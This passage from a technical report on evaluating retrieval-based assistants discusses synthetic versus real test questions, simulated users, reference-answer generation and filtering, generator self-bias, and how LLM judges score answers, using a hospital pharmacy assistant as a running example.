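Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, also found a large gap, even with a better-instructed generator. They took 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They showed GPT-5.2 some real queries as examples of style, but the queries it wrote averaged 21.5 words, compared with 7.0 in the logs. Another model then shortened these to keywords, which reduced the average to 6.5.

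Hussain and Nielbo wanted to know whether HyDE was worth the extra time it takes. In this technique, a language model first writes a hypothetical answer, and the software then looks for passages that resemble it. Producing an answer this way took 96 seconds on average, compared with 37 for a hybrid search. HyDE found at least one source for a larger share of queries than the hybrid search did. The difference was 32.9 percentage points on the shortened generated queries and 14.2 points on real ones (86.4% against 72.2%). The paper's main comparison shows a larger gap between generated and real queries, with over 90% of generated queries needing help from a language model against 27.8% of real ones, but these two percentages do not seem to have been calculated in the same way.

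The better design also differed between real and generated queries. Hussain and Nielbo tried a policy that starts with the hybrid search and uses a language model only if that finds nothing. On a five-point scale, this policy scored 0.14 points higher than always using HyDE on real queries, but 0.14 points lower on the shortened generated queries. A model judge gave these quality scores, but the share of queries with a source does not depend on any judge.

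Matching the average length of real queries was not enough to make the shortened queries representative. About 95% of the shortened queries were in keyword style, compared with 40% of the real ones, and the shortened queries had a richer vocabulary. An encyclopedia's readers mostly look up names and topics, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital.

### Simulated users in conversations

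A conversational test can also be too easy because the simulated user can be more helpful than a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. They also scored how closely simulators resembled people on an index from 0 to 100, which combined six measures covering behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

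People were terser than GPT-4o and volunteered less information. Of their messages, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when asked and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote in full sentences and finished in three. The hospital would have the same problem if a simulated nurse stated the child's age, weight and kidney function in the first message, because the assistant would never have to ask for them.

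Other comparisons also found that simulated users behave differently from real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, and simulators that worked from a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and were more easily satisfied, though the differences varied by domain. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people mostly worked towards a plan step by step, whereas simulators more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

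Telling the simulator to behave more like a person may not help. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The experiment covered only 50 tasks and one model, so a better prompt may exist.

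Training on real conversations looks more promising. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical support conversations from a telecommunications company. Human volunteers had trouble telling the best model's conversations from real ones. But a hospital has no such archive before launch. Also, the four ready-made simulators of this kind that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse than most general models.

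The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues were also playing customers, and a nurse who has someone waiting for care may be even less patient. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. For the hospital, this could mean asking a few nurses to work through 20 or 30 conversations and checking whether the assistant does about as well as it did with simulated nurses.

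### Checks that need few or no labels

The hospital can compare generated and authentic questions before it runs the assistant. Kucia and Gawlik propose comparing topic mix, length, concentration on particular sources, and the share of questions that the documents cannot answer. Software can measure length without any labels. To compare topic mix, someone has to sort both sets into the same topics, perhaps with a model's help. It is better to take the topics from the authentic questions, as Kucia and Gawlik did, because a list made from the documents would leave out whatever the documents do not cover. For the last two comparisons, someone who knows the protocols has to find the right protocol for each authentic question or note that there is none. At a minute each, 60 questions would take the pharmacist an hour.

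The Jensen–Shannon divergence summarizes the difference in topic mix as a single number. It measures how far two distributions lie from their average, from 0 bits if they are identical to 1 bit if they have nothing in common. In Warsaw it was 0.203 bits. For comparison, the divergence would be 0.19 bits if dosing questions made up 20% of one set and 70% of another, with all other questions counted as a single topic. Small samples differ by chance, but this explains little of the gap in Warsaw, since random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only about 0.016 bits.

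These comparisons can miss differences that nobody thought to measure. A more general test is to train a classifier to tell authentic from generated text and test it on unseen examples. If the test contains equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them. Veyret and colleagues found that such a classifier distinguished single customer messages written by a prompted GPT-4o-mini from authentic ones with an accuracy of 0.929, but reached only 0.636 for one of their trained models. On whole conversations, its accuracy was at least 0.977 for every simulator, including the one that volunteers could hardly distinguish from real customers. The classifier may therefore be detecting habits that no reader would notice and that do not affect the score. This method also needs many more authentic examples than a short survey provides.

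The university team with the simulated lecturer asked a model judge whether the questions looked realistic, but high marks from a judge are weak evidence of realism if real users write less coherently than models do. In a study by Veyret and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave simulated customers played by the same model 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52, but human volunteers rated that model's conversations the least realistic of all.

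### Reweighting a score to match real use

If the generated set has the right topics in the wrong proportions, the hospital can correct the score without writing new questions. Suppose that dosing questions make up 20% of the generated set but 70% of real use, and that the assistant passes on 60% of them and on 95% of the rest. The generated set then gives a pass rate of

0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 95% = 88%

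and the proportions of real use give

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 95% = 70.5%

This is the same as counting each dosing question 3.5 times (0.70 ÷ 0.20) and each of the other questions 0.375 times (0.30 ÷ 0.80). The general method is called importance sampling. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies it to programming benchmarks, with a weight for each prompt instead of each topic. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish a score weighted by real use next to the ordinary average.

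The corrected figure is more accurate but less precise. With 2,000 generated questions, 400 of them about dosing, the 95% margin of error grows from about 1.3 percentage points to 3.4, because those 400 now determine most of the result. The 70% is also an estimate. If it comes from 60 survey questions, its margin is about 12 points, and each point moves the pass rate by 0.35 points, which adds about 4 points of uncertainty. Together, the margin is √(3.4² + 4.1²), or a little over 5 points, not counting the judge's errors. At this stage, another 60 real questions would improve the estimate more than another 2,000 generated ones.

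Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of question that the generator never wrote. In Warsaw, no generated questions covered the academic calendar, so there were none to weight more heavily. Suppose 10% of ward questions were of a missing kind, such as questions about drugs that no protocol covers. The 70.5% would then apply only to the other 90%, and the true overall rate could be anywhere from 63.5% to 73.5%. To narrow this range, the hospital would have to write questions of the missing kind, and it could use the survey answers as models.

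Reweighting by topic also works only if generated and authentic questions on the same topic are equally difficult. The Warsaw results cast doubt on this. The fall in Hit@5 remained after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest topics that the two sets shared. Reweighting would therefore not have closed the gap. The hospital could use narrower groups, such as short dosing questions that leave out the patient's weight, but each group would then contain fewer questions.

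### Generated sets as coverage tests

Kucia and Gawlik think a broad generated set is still useful for testing whether a system can find well-specified information anywhere in its documents, and that it misleads only when a developer treats it as a sample of future use. They seem right, because authentic questions leave much of the material untested. Answering the students' questions in Warsaw took 53 pages, about a third as many as the generated questions reached.

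In a pharmacy, some of the least requested protocols may be the most dangerous to get wrong. If the assistant cannot find the protocol for a rare antidote, a hundred survey questions will probably not reveal the failure, but five generated questions about that protocol might. Spreading generated questions evenly over the documents helps find such failures, but separate evidence is needed on whether the resulting set ranks competing systems correctly or favours the model that wrote it. The hospital can list the protocols on which the assistant failed and exclude the generated questions from its estimated pass rate for ordinary use.

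## Generating reference answers, and which decisions a generated test set can support

A judge that compares answers with a reference needs one for each of the 2,000 questions, and the pharmacist has no time to write them. Usually, the model that writes a question also writes its reference answer, with the protocol passage in view. Some of these answers will still be wrong or unclear. Filters can remove many of the bad items, but they also tend to remove hard and vague questions, which changes what the final score means.

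### From a passage to a question and answer

The following procedure combines steps from several tools, including *YourBench* (2025), an open-source program that turns a collection of documents into a test set:

1. Software picks a passage from the protocols, say the section on infusing an antibiotic. YourBench also gives the model a summary of the whole document, because a table of infusion rates may make little sense alone.
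2. A model writes a question, an answer and an exact quotation from the passage that supports the answer.
3. Software looks for the quotation in the passage. YourBench scores the match from 0 to 1 and requires more than 0.85, which allows for small copying errors.
4. A search system receives the question alone, and the item survives only if the original passage is the top result. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, used this round-trip filter on questions for training judges.
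5. A second model checks that the passage answers the question, and that it gives only one answer.
6. The pharmacist checks a random sample of the remaining items.

Twenty trained annotators compared about 2,000 YourBench questions with their source passages. They found about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the passage. At that rate, about 300 of the hospital's 2,000 questions would be faulty. The best generator reached 96%, but its questions were less varied. The annotators saw only the passage, so they would not have noticed an answer from a superseded protocol.

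Long answers may need more editing. In *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), annotators held 110 conversations with a retrieval assistant, editing its answers as they went, and changed the answer in 92% of turns. But the assistant's model is weak by current standards, and many of the changes may have improved completeness or style instead of correcting facts.

### What the filters remove besides errors

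The quotation check removes answers that the model made up, but not answers that misuse a genuine quotation, for instance by giving an adult infusion rate for a child. It also makes it harder to include questions that no single sentence answers. A nurse may need a dose from one protocol and an adjustment for poor kidney function from another, and if no protocol covers a drug, there is nothing to quote. According to *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, questions that combine distant sections are the hardest kind to generate well.

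The round-trip filter removes questions too general to belong to any one passage, such as "What is the maximum dose?", even though ward staff do ask them. It also removes clear questions that the search system handles badly. If the hospital filters with the assistant's own retriever, retrieval will work for every question that remains, so the test can no longer detect retrieval errors. It would be safer to use a different search system and keep each question whose source passage appears in the top ten results, though this would still lose some hard questions.

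The answerability check removes questions that have no answer or more than one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts, rejected a question if a model with access to search asked for clarification, gave several possible answers or gave one that depended on interpretation. This removed 10.6% of the direct questions. The rule suits a test of recall, but in the pharmacy it would remove the questions that test whether the assistant asks for a child's weight when it is missing.

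These questions are hard to replace by simply asking a model for more. When Katsis and colleagues tried to generate unanswerable questions with a model, the documents often answered them at least in part. Altering answerable questions, as CoverSynth does, looks more promising.

Filtering out questions that give away their own answers can also reduce the share of complex questions in a test set. In *RARE* (2026), which generated 48,000 candidate questions in four domains, 63% to 81% of one-step questions passed this filter, compared with 52% to 69% of four-step questions.

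### Filtering by agreement among models

Some developers keep an item only if several strong models agree with its reference answer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgment in long tasks, applied this filter to 729 questions and kept the 502 on which all four model judges chose the labelled answer. Some of the other 227 probably had bad labels or no clear answer. Others may have been good questions that at least one model got wrong, and filtering this way does not separate the two groups.

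*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measured this effect on grammar tests. The tests had 348 pairs of sentences in English and 1,693 in Quebec French, with the acceptable sentence in each pair labeled. Either 12 or about 20 people had judged each pair. Three recent models checked the labels, and ten smaller models took the tests.

Among pairs whose label most people supported, the smaller models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those the main checker flagged than on the rest. Deleting every pair it flagged raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random had no effect. In the French set, the checker flagged 426 pairs, but most native speakers had agreed with the label on 341 of them. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed.

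The checkers also missed most of the bad labels in English. When they chose between the two sentences, they agreed with the majority of people on about 94% to 95% of pairs, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, compared with 47% for a single human judge.

Models don't cause all of the effect, because pairs that one person flagged were also harder than average, by 13.7 points. The effect may be smaller in a pharmacy, where a protocol usually determines the answer. Still, Tang and Qu's advice to send flagged items to people instead of deleting them seems sensible for any subject.

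Other filtering rules make a test harder. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, drops questions that a model answers correctly in repeated attempts. The model-based filter in *UQ* (2025), which kept 7,685 of 33,916 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange websites, also made the set substantially harder. An assistant's pass rate on a filtered set therefore depends partly on the developer's filtering rule.

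The pharmacist should check a random sample of the items that passed the filters, to estimate how many are wrong, and some of the items that models flagged. Checking 30 items at two minutes each would take an hour. If all 30 were correct, up to about 10% of the reference answers could still be wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer cleaned questions for training, suggests another way to find suspicious items. If a weak model does better than a strong one on a question, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong.

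### Ranking systems with generated questions

An imperfect test set can still be useful if it ranks systems in the same order as real questions with expert answers would. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested this on four datasets. Two were public sets based on Wikipedia. The other two came from the software company Pega and contained real questions to its internal assistants, with answers that experts had checked and edited. For each dataset, the paper compared 94 to 100 human questions with 100 questions that GPT-4o wrote from the documents, without any of the filters described above.

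One experiment used the same answering model with four retrieval settings, which gave it one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten however poorly they matched the question. The other experiment kept retrieval the same and varied the answering model, using five models (four on one dataset).

To compare the rankings, van Elburg and colleagues used Kendall's tau (τ). For each pair of systems, one checks whether both question sets put the two systems in the same order:

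τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Four systems make six pairs, so two rankings that disagree on one pair have τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

For the retrieval settings, tau averaged 0.84 with BLEU, or about one swapped pair for every two datasets. It averaged 0.67 with ROUGE and with a measure of similarity in meaning. The model rankings were unstable. Tau was often low, and it was negative on some combinations of dataset and measure, where models that did worse on human questions tended to do better on the generated ones.

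The retrieval result is encouraging but rests on very few systems. Two random rankings of four systems differ by at most one swapped pair one time in six, so such agreement on a single dataset is weak evidence. Agreement across four datasets is harder to attribute to chance, but van Elburg and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had so few systems. The comparison was also fairly easy, since more context usually improved the answers on both kinds of question.

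Context precision, for which a model grades whether the search results put relevant passages first, failed even in this experiment, with an average tau of only 0.08. The top passage was usually enough for the generated questions, but the version limited to one passage did clearly worse on most of the human sets.

The experiment also mainly varied the number of passages the system retrieved, rather than its search method. When Kucia and Gawlik compared search methods, a slower one scored better on generated questions but no better on students' short questions. A developer can probably use generated questions to choose the number of passages, but should use real ones to choose the search method.

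The ranking of models may have been less stable because the generated questions were mostly simpler and more specific than human ones, which could suit some models' writing styles better than others. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o both wrote the questions and was one of the models tested. Wrong or oddly worded reference answers cannot fully explain the instability, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that use no reference.

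YourBench had a better result for comparing models. For less than $15, it generated multiple-choice questions on seven subjects from Wikipedia pages to imitate parts of MMLU, a well-known exam benchmark. When scores were averaged over subjects, the new questions ranked the models in exactly the same order as the originals. But that comparison used only seven averages, and the rank correlation across all 56 combinations of subject and model was 0.30. Multiple-choice questions also hide differences in writing style. A hospital that compares similar models on free-text answers about one subject should expect less reliable results than the averages suggest.

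### Whether a generated test favours its author

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separately measured the advantage a model gets by writing the test items and the advantage it gets by also grading them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English. The researchers defined self-bias as the difference between a model's average rank (from 1 to 3) on its own benchmark and its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks.

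When an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model came first on its own benchmark. Part of the advantage came from repetitive writing, and keeping only the 50 least repetitive of the 200 texts reduced it. Models that wrote a reference translation together with each text also produced texts they could translate well. A model that writes questions and answers together may similarly avoid questions it finds hard.

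The hospital's problem is probably milder, because models write English much better than Bemba. The advantage was small when the texts were in English. On a separate test with English and Korean chat prompts, it was close to zero for two of the models, although GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others did. The three models also ranked clearly weaker open models in a consistent order, so self-bias matters most when the candidates are close in quality.

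*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found self-bias on mathematics and language understanding tests. A model that scored exactly average among the comparison models on a human benchmark would typically score about 10% above average on its own mathematics questions and 6% above on its own language questions. The paper attributed 67% of this bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong reference answers. A model that makes a mistake when writing the reference answer often repeats it when taking the test.

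This can distort a score considerably. Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's reference answers are wrong and two assistants each answer 80% of the questions correctly. The first makes mistakes unrelated to those in the references. It passes on 80% of the questions with correct references and on none of the others, so its pass rate is 0.9 × 80% = 72%. The second repeats every wrong reference answer, so its pass rate is 80% + 10% = 90%. The assistants are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 18 points. Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. In mathematics, a model used as a grader marked about 12% of the generators' answers as wrong. Answers written from a protocol should be wrong less often than answers a model has to work out.

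If wrong references are the main cause, self-bias should shrink when something other than a model determines the right answer. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of rules about software versions, supports this. Ordinary software labelled every item, and no model did significantly better on items from its own developer's models. However, the largest gap was 10 points and each model had only 60 such items, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. In *MentalBench* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric diagnosis, GPT-5.1 also showed little difference, scoring 35.5% on cases it had written and 36.0% and 36.7% on cases by two other models.

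Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Silencer, uses several models to generate test sets. The models pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and revise their reference answers after seeing the others' answers. Software then merges the sets, giving more weight to sets whose scores agree with those on the merged set. On average, this raised the correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

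Merging was the most effective step. In mathematics, the changes to individual questions raised the correlation from 0.786 to 0.837, merging raised it to 0.922, and weighting to 0.939. The hospital could probably get much of the benefit by having three models from different developers write a third of the questions each, although merging cannot remove mistakes that all three share. The hospital can also easily exclude any model it is considering for the assistant from writing questions.

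### Inflated scores and fairer comparisons

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied a test collection for search engines with 51 human queries and 31 generated ones. Both people and GPT-4 judged which search results were relevant. The researchers used a regression to separate the effects on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a search engine orders its results.

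They estimated that replacing human judgments with GPT-4's raised scores by 0.207, and that queries written by GPT-4 raised scores by 0.059 when humans did the judging. GPT-4's judgments raised the scores of GPT-based systems by a further 0.018, which is too small to distinguish from chance, though a second measure showed a small advantage. In this collection, generated data inflated all systems' scores much more than it favoured particular systems. Two earlier studies, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) and *SynDL* (2024), also found little or no advantage for systems that used the same model.

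The hospital cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In experiments by van Elburg and colleagues, systems scored higher on generated questions, and the models Katsis and colleagues tested seemed more faithful to their sources in generated conversations than in human ones. But YourBench's questions were harder than the exam questions they imitated. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the generator, the filters and the judge, so a generated set alone cannot establish an absolute pass rate.

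### Matching the test set to the decision

None of these studies directly tested whether a generated set catches regressions, where an update makes the assistant worse. It probably can, because the hospital can use the same questions before and after the update, and many flaws in them will affect both runs alike. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 answers change from pass to fail and 30 change from fail to pass. The pass rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √90 ÷ 2,000, or 0.9 points. With two separate sets of 2,000 questions, the margin would be about 2.3 points, and the hospital could not tell the fall from chance.

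The pharmacist can then read some of the 60 new failures to see whether the answers really got worse. But if the update replaces the answering model, the comparison has the same problems as any other choice between models.

| Decision | Does the evidence support a generated set? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Tune retrieval | Yes for the number of passages, though from few systems. No for the search method. | Do not filter questions with a retriever under test. Confirm the choice on 50 to 100 real questions. |
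| Choose a model | Only to rule out clearly weaker models. Rankings of similar models are unreliable. | Use several generators, none of them a candidate. Have an expert compare the finalists' answers to real questions without knowing which model wrote them. |
| Catch regressions | Probably, for the kinds of question in the set, but there is little direct evidence. | Keep the questions, reference answers and judge fixed. Have an expert read a sample of new failures. |
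| State an absolute pass rate | No. The score depends on the generator, the filters and the judge. | Have experts label answers to a random sample of real questions, and report the generated set's score separately. |

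## Deciding what the judge is shown and how it scores

The hospital now has 2,000 questions, the protocol passages they are based on, and model-written reference answers, some of which are wrong. It still has to decide which of these to put in the judge's prompt and what kind of verdict to ask for. Even a strong judge can pass a dangerous answer if nothing in the prompt shows that the answer is wrong.

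### Five ways to grade one answer

Suppose a nurse asks how to infuse 1 g of an antibiotic. The hospital's protocol says to dilute it in 250 ml and run it over at least 100 minutes, although many other hospitals allow 60. The assistant answers, "Dilute in 250 ml and infuse over 60 minutes." Five judge set-ups would treat this answer differently.

| Set-up | Available besides question and answer | Likely result | Typical weakness |
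|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free judge | Nothing | Pass, because 60 minutes is common practice | Misses departures from local rules |
| Source-grounded judge | The protocol passage | Fail, because the passage says 100 minutes | Depends on having the right, current passage |
| Judge with a reference answer | "Dilute in 250 ml and infuse over at least 100 minutes" | Fail, because the times differ | Repeats mistakes in the reference and may reject other good answers |
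| Judge with a rubric | "States the volume" and "States an infusion time" | Pass, because the answer does both | Misses errors that no criterion covers |
| Executable check | A table of maximum infusion rates | Fail, because 1,000 mg ÷ 60 is 16.7 mg a minute and the limit is 10 | Covers only rules that somebody has programmed |

### When the judge has to work out the answer itself

A reference-free judge can rely only on what its model learned in training. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats such a judge as a solver that works out its own answer and passes the assistant's answer if the two match.

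The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a judge separates right from wrong answers. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The model makes three assumptions:

- The judge's own answer is right with probability c, its competence, whatever the assistant answered.
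- There are k possible answers, and when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong ones.
- The judge passes an answer only if it matches its own.

A right answer therefore passes with probability c. A wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1).

Call these two pass rates s and f. The right answer scores higher with probability s(1 − f), and the two tie with probability sf + (1 − s)(1 − f). Adding the first to half of the second gives AUC = (1 + s − f) ÷ 2, which is also the average of sensitivity and specificity. Substituting the two pass rates gives

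AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) ÷ (2(k − 1))

With four options, a judge with c = 0.8 has an AUC of 0.5 + 2.2 ÷ 6 = 0.87, and a judge with c = 0.3 has 0.5 + 0.2 ÷ 6 = 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Free text allows so many wrong answers that two independent mistakes almost never match, and the AUC approaches (1 + c) ÷ 2, which gives 0.90 and 0.65 for the same two judges.

A judge with an AUC of 0.65 may be failing right answers or passing wrong ones. Under these assumptions, the judge with c = 0.3 passes no wrong free-text answers but fails 70% of the right ones. If it instead passed every answer to a question it could not solve, it would pass all the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and its AUC would still be 0.65. The lenient medical judges described earlier look more like this second kind.

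The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful when the judge and the assistant learned from similar texts. Let ρ be the share of the assistant's wrong answers for which the judge arrives at the same wrong answer. Then

AUC = (1 + c − ρ) ÷ 2

With c = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the AUC is 0.85. With c = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, it is 0.45, so the judge ranks wrong answers above right ones slightly more often than the reverse. This could happen on questions where the protocol differs from common practice, because both models may have learned the common practice.

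Chen, Wei and colleagues tested the formula with Claude Sonnet judging answers by a smaller model, Claude Haiku. They estimated c by having Sonnet answer the questions itself. On research mathematics with five options, c was 0.267 and the AUC was 0.489, no better than chance. On factual questions with free-text answers, c was 0.567. The formula predicts an AUC of 0.783 for that value, and the measured AUC was 0.735. When Haiku judged its own answers to the factual questions, the AUC was 0.634, while the formula predicts 0.817. Haiku may have repeated its mistakes when judging, but noise in its scores would also lower the AUC.

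In one of the five comparisons, the AUC was higher than the formula's maximum (0.794 against 0.694). That comparison mixed easy and hard questions, so a judge could beat chance by giving low scores to any answer to a hard question. The formula therefore works best as a rough upper limit. The hospital can still estimate c with little effort by having the judge answer some of the test questions without the protocols. It should count unfinished answers as wrong. Counting them this way lowered Sonnet's estimated competence from 0.840 to 0.626 on a set of graduate science questions.

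### When checking is easier than solving

The solver model underestimates a judge when an answer can be checked without solving the question. An extreme example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one only requires following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes a small trained model that accurately distinguished valid routes from invalid ones but could not produce a single valid one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, three models were also better at judging the steps of their own solutions than at writing correct steps.

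However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that checking can be harder than solving when many answers are acceptable, because a solver needs to produce only one of them while a checker has to decide every borderline case. *S2J* (2025) found that better solvers were better judges, but that models still often misjudged answers to problems they could solve.

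A judge has little to check an isolated fact against. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models can be better at checking a fact than at recalling it, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training. In the pharmacy, a judge can check the arithmetic of a child's dose if the answer gives the weight and the dose per kilogram. It cannot check "60 minutes" this way, because nothing in the answer shows that the protocol's figure is 100 minutes.

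A stronger model has more public pharmacology to draw on, which raises c on questions a textbook could answer, but it still has no access to an unpublished protocol. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims about documents. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals the AUC for pass-or-fail verdicts. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, so the cheapest judge with the documents did far better than the most expensive one without them.

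In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its passages did not give enough information to say. A judge given only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it noted that one of them included a price range.

### What a source or a reference answer adds

Kumar and colleagues also compared sources with reference answers. For question answering, the source was a short text containing the relevant knowledge. For news summaries, the source was the original article and the reference was a human-written summary.

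| Shown to the judge | Balanced accuracy, question answering | Balanced accuracy, news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

Each question had one correct answer, so the judge only had to compare two short texts. Part of the reference's advantage is built in, because correct answers repeat the reference, which makes them easy to recognise. This does not help with wrong answers, and the judge caught 88% of those with the reference and 85% with the source, a much smaller difference. The question-answering comparison was exploratory, but two repeat runs gave nearly the same results.

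A good summary of a news article may include facts that the reference summary leaves out. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw only the article, and 70% when it also saw the reference. It seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as errors even when the article supported them. This result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, though it recurred in two repeat runs.

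Many pharmacy questions fall between these two cases. "Over how long?" has one answer, but a question about managing a drug interaction can have several right answers. If the judge sees only one reference answer to the interaction question, it could reject good advice, so showing it the protocol itself would be safer.

A judge can be too strict even when the reference is correct. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, a judge given the official answers wrongly failed 10.8% of cases and wrongly passed only 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific. These figures give the judge a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. Its raw pass rate would have understated the system's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

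A judge that checks answers against a source needs the right source. Kumar and colleagues found that the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with a passage belonging to a different question. Irrelevant text did less harm when the correct source was also present. Placing that source among ten other documents lowered recall, the share of errors found, by at most five percentage points. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms by about a seventh and hardly affected recall. Asking the judge to restate a long source before grading lowered its accuracy.

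The hospital should also consider where the judge's passages come from. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a policy assistant for students and gave the judge the same passages that the assistant had retrieved. The judge's agreement with human raters had a kappa of 0.400 on whether answers followed those passages, but only 0.144 on whether answers were correct. The judge also gave higher scores for correctness, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against the raters' 1.24. One possible reason is that an answer can follow the retrieved passages even when the retriever has found the wrong ones. If the pharmacy assistant retrieves an adult protocol for a child, a judge shown that protocol will probably pass the adult dose.

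For a generated question, the hospital can avoid this by giving the judge the passage the question was written from. For an authentic question, a person or a separate search system has to find the protocol that applies. Checking whether the assistant's answer is faithful to the passages it retrieved is still useful as a second test, because it helps separate retrieval errors from writing errors.

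Sources, references and rubrics do not always help with long documents. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on texts averaging about 9,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). References raised average accuracy from 0.549 to 0.817 on tasks that checked a final answer. Rubrics raised it from 0.548 to 0.708 on one set of research reports. On medical reviews neither helped, and accuracy stayed near 0.5. Across the tasks that had references, giving the judge both references and rubrics produced an average accuracy of 0.579, slightly below the 0.587 for references alone. The pharmacy's answers are much shorter, but adding material to the prompt may not make the judge better there either.

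### When the judge and the reference disagree

A judge that has the correct reference may still not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and tested whether 13 judges would grade against the supplied reference, as instructed. The judges often rejected answers that matched it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points across four datasets when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and by 8 to 22 points when the replacement was plausible.

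This depended on what the judge had learned in training. When the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was also small for facts that change quickly, where a model is likely to have weaker expectations. In the pharmacy, a judge that expects 60 minutes might therefore fail an assistant that correctly answers 100.

Some judges were much less affected. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on any dataset. On one dataset, Qwen-3-30B lost 29 points with random replacements, but the version that reasons before answering lost only 7. Changing the prompt is less reliable than choosing such a judge. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on that dataset from 37 points to 23. Telling it to reason step by step helped with plausible replacements, but with random replacements on science questions, its loss rose from 49 points to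 66.

Judges can also follow a reference that is wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studied judges that checked the values an AI agent passes to other software, such as the date in a booking. On two benchmarks, when the researchers put a wrong value in the reference, the four judges accepted 15 to 57 percentage points fewer of the correct values and 20 to 58 points more of the wrong ones. They reversed many verdicts that had been right without the reference.

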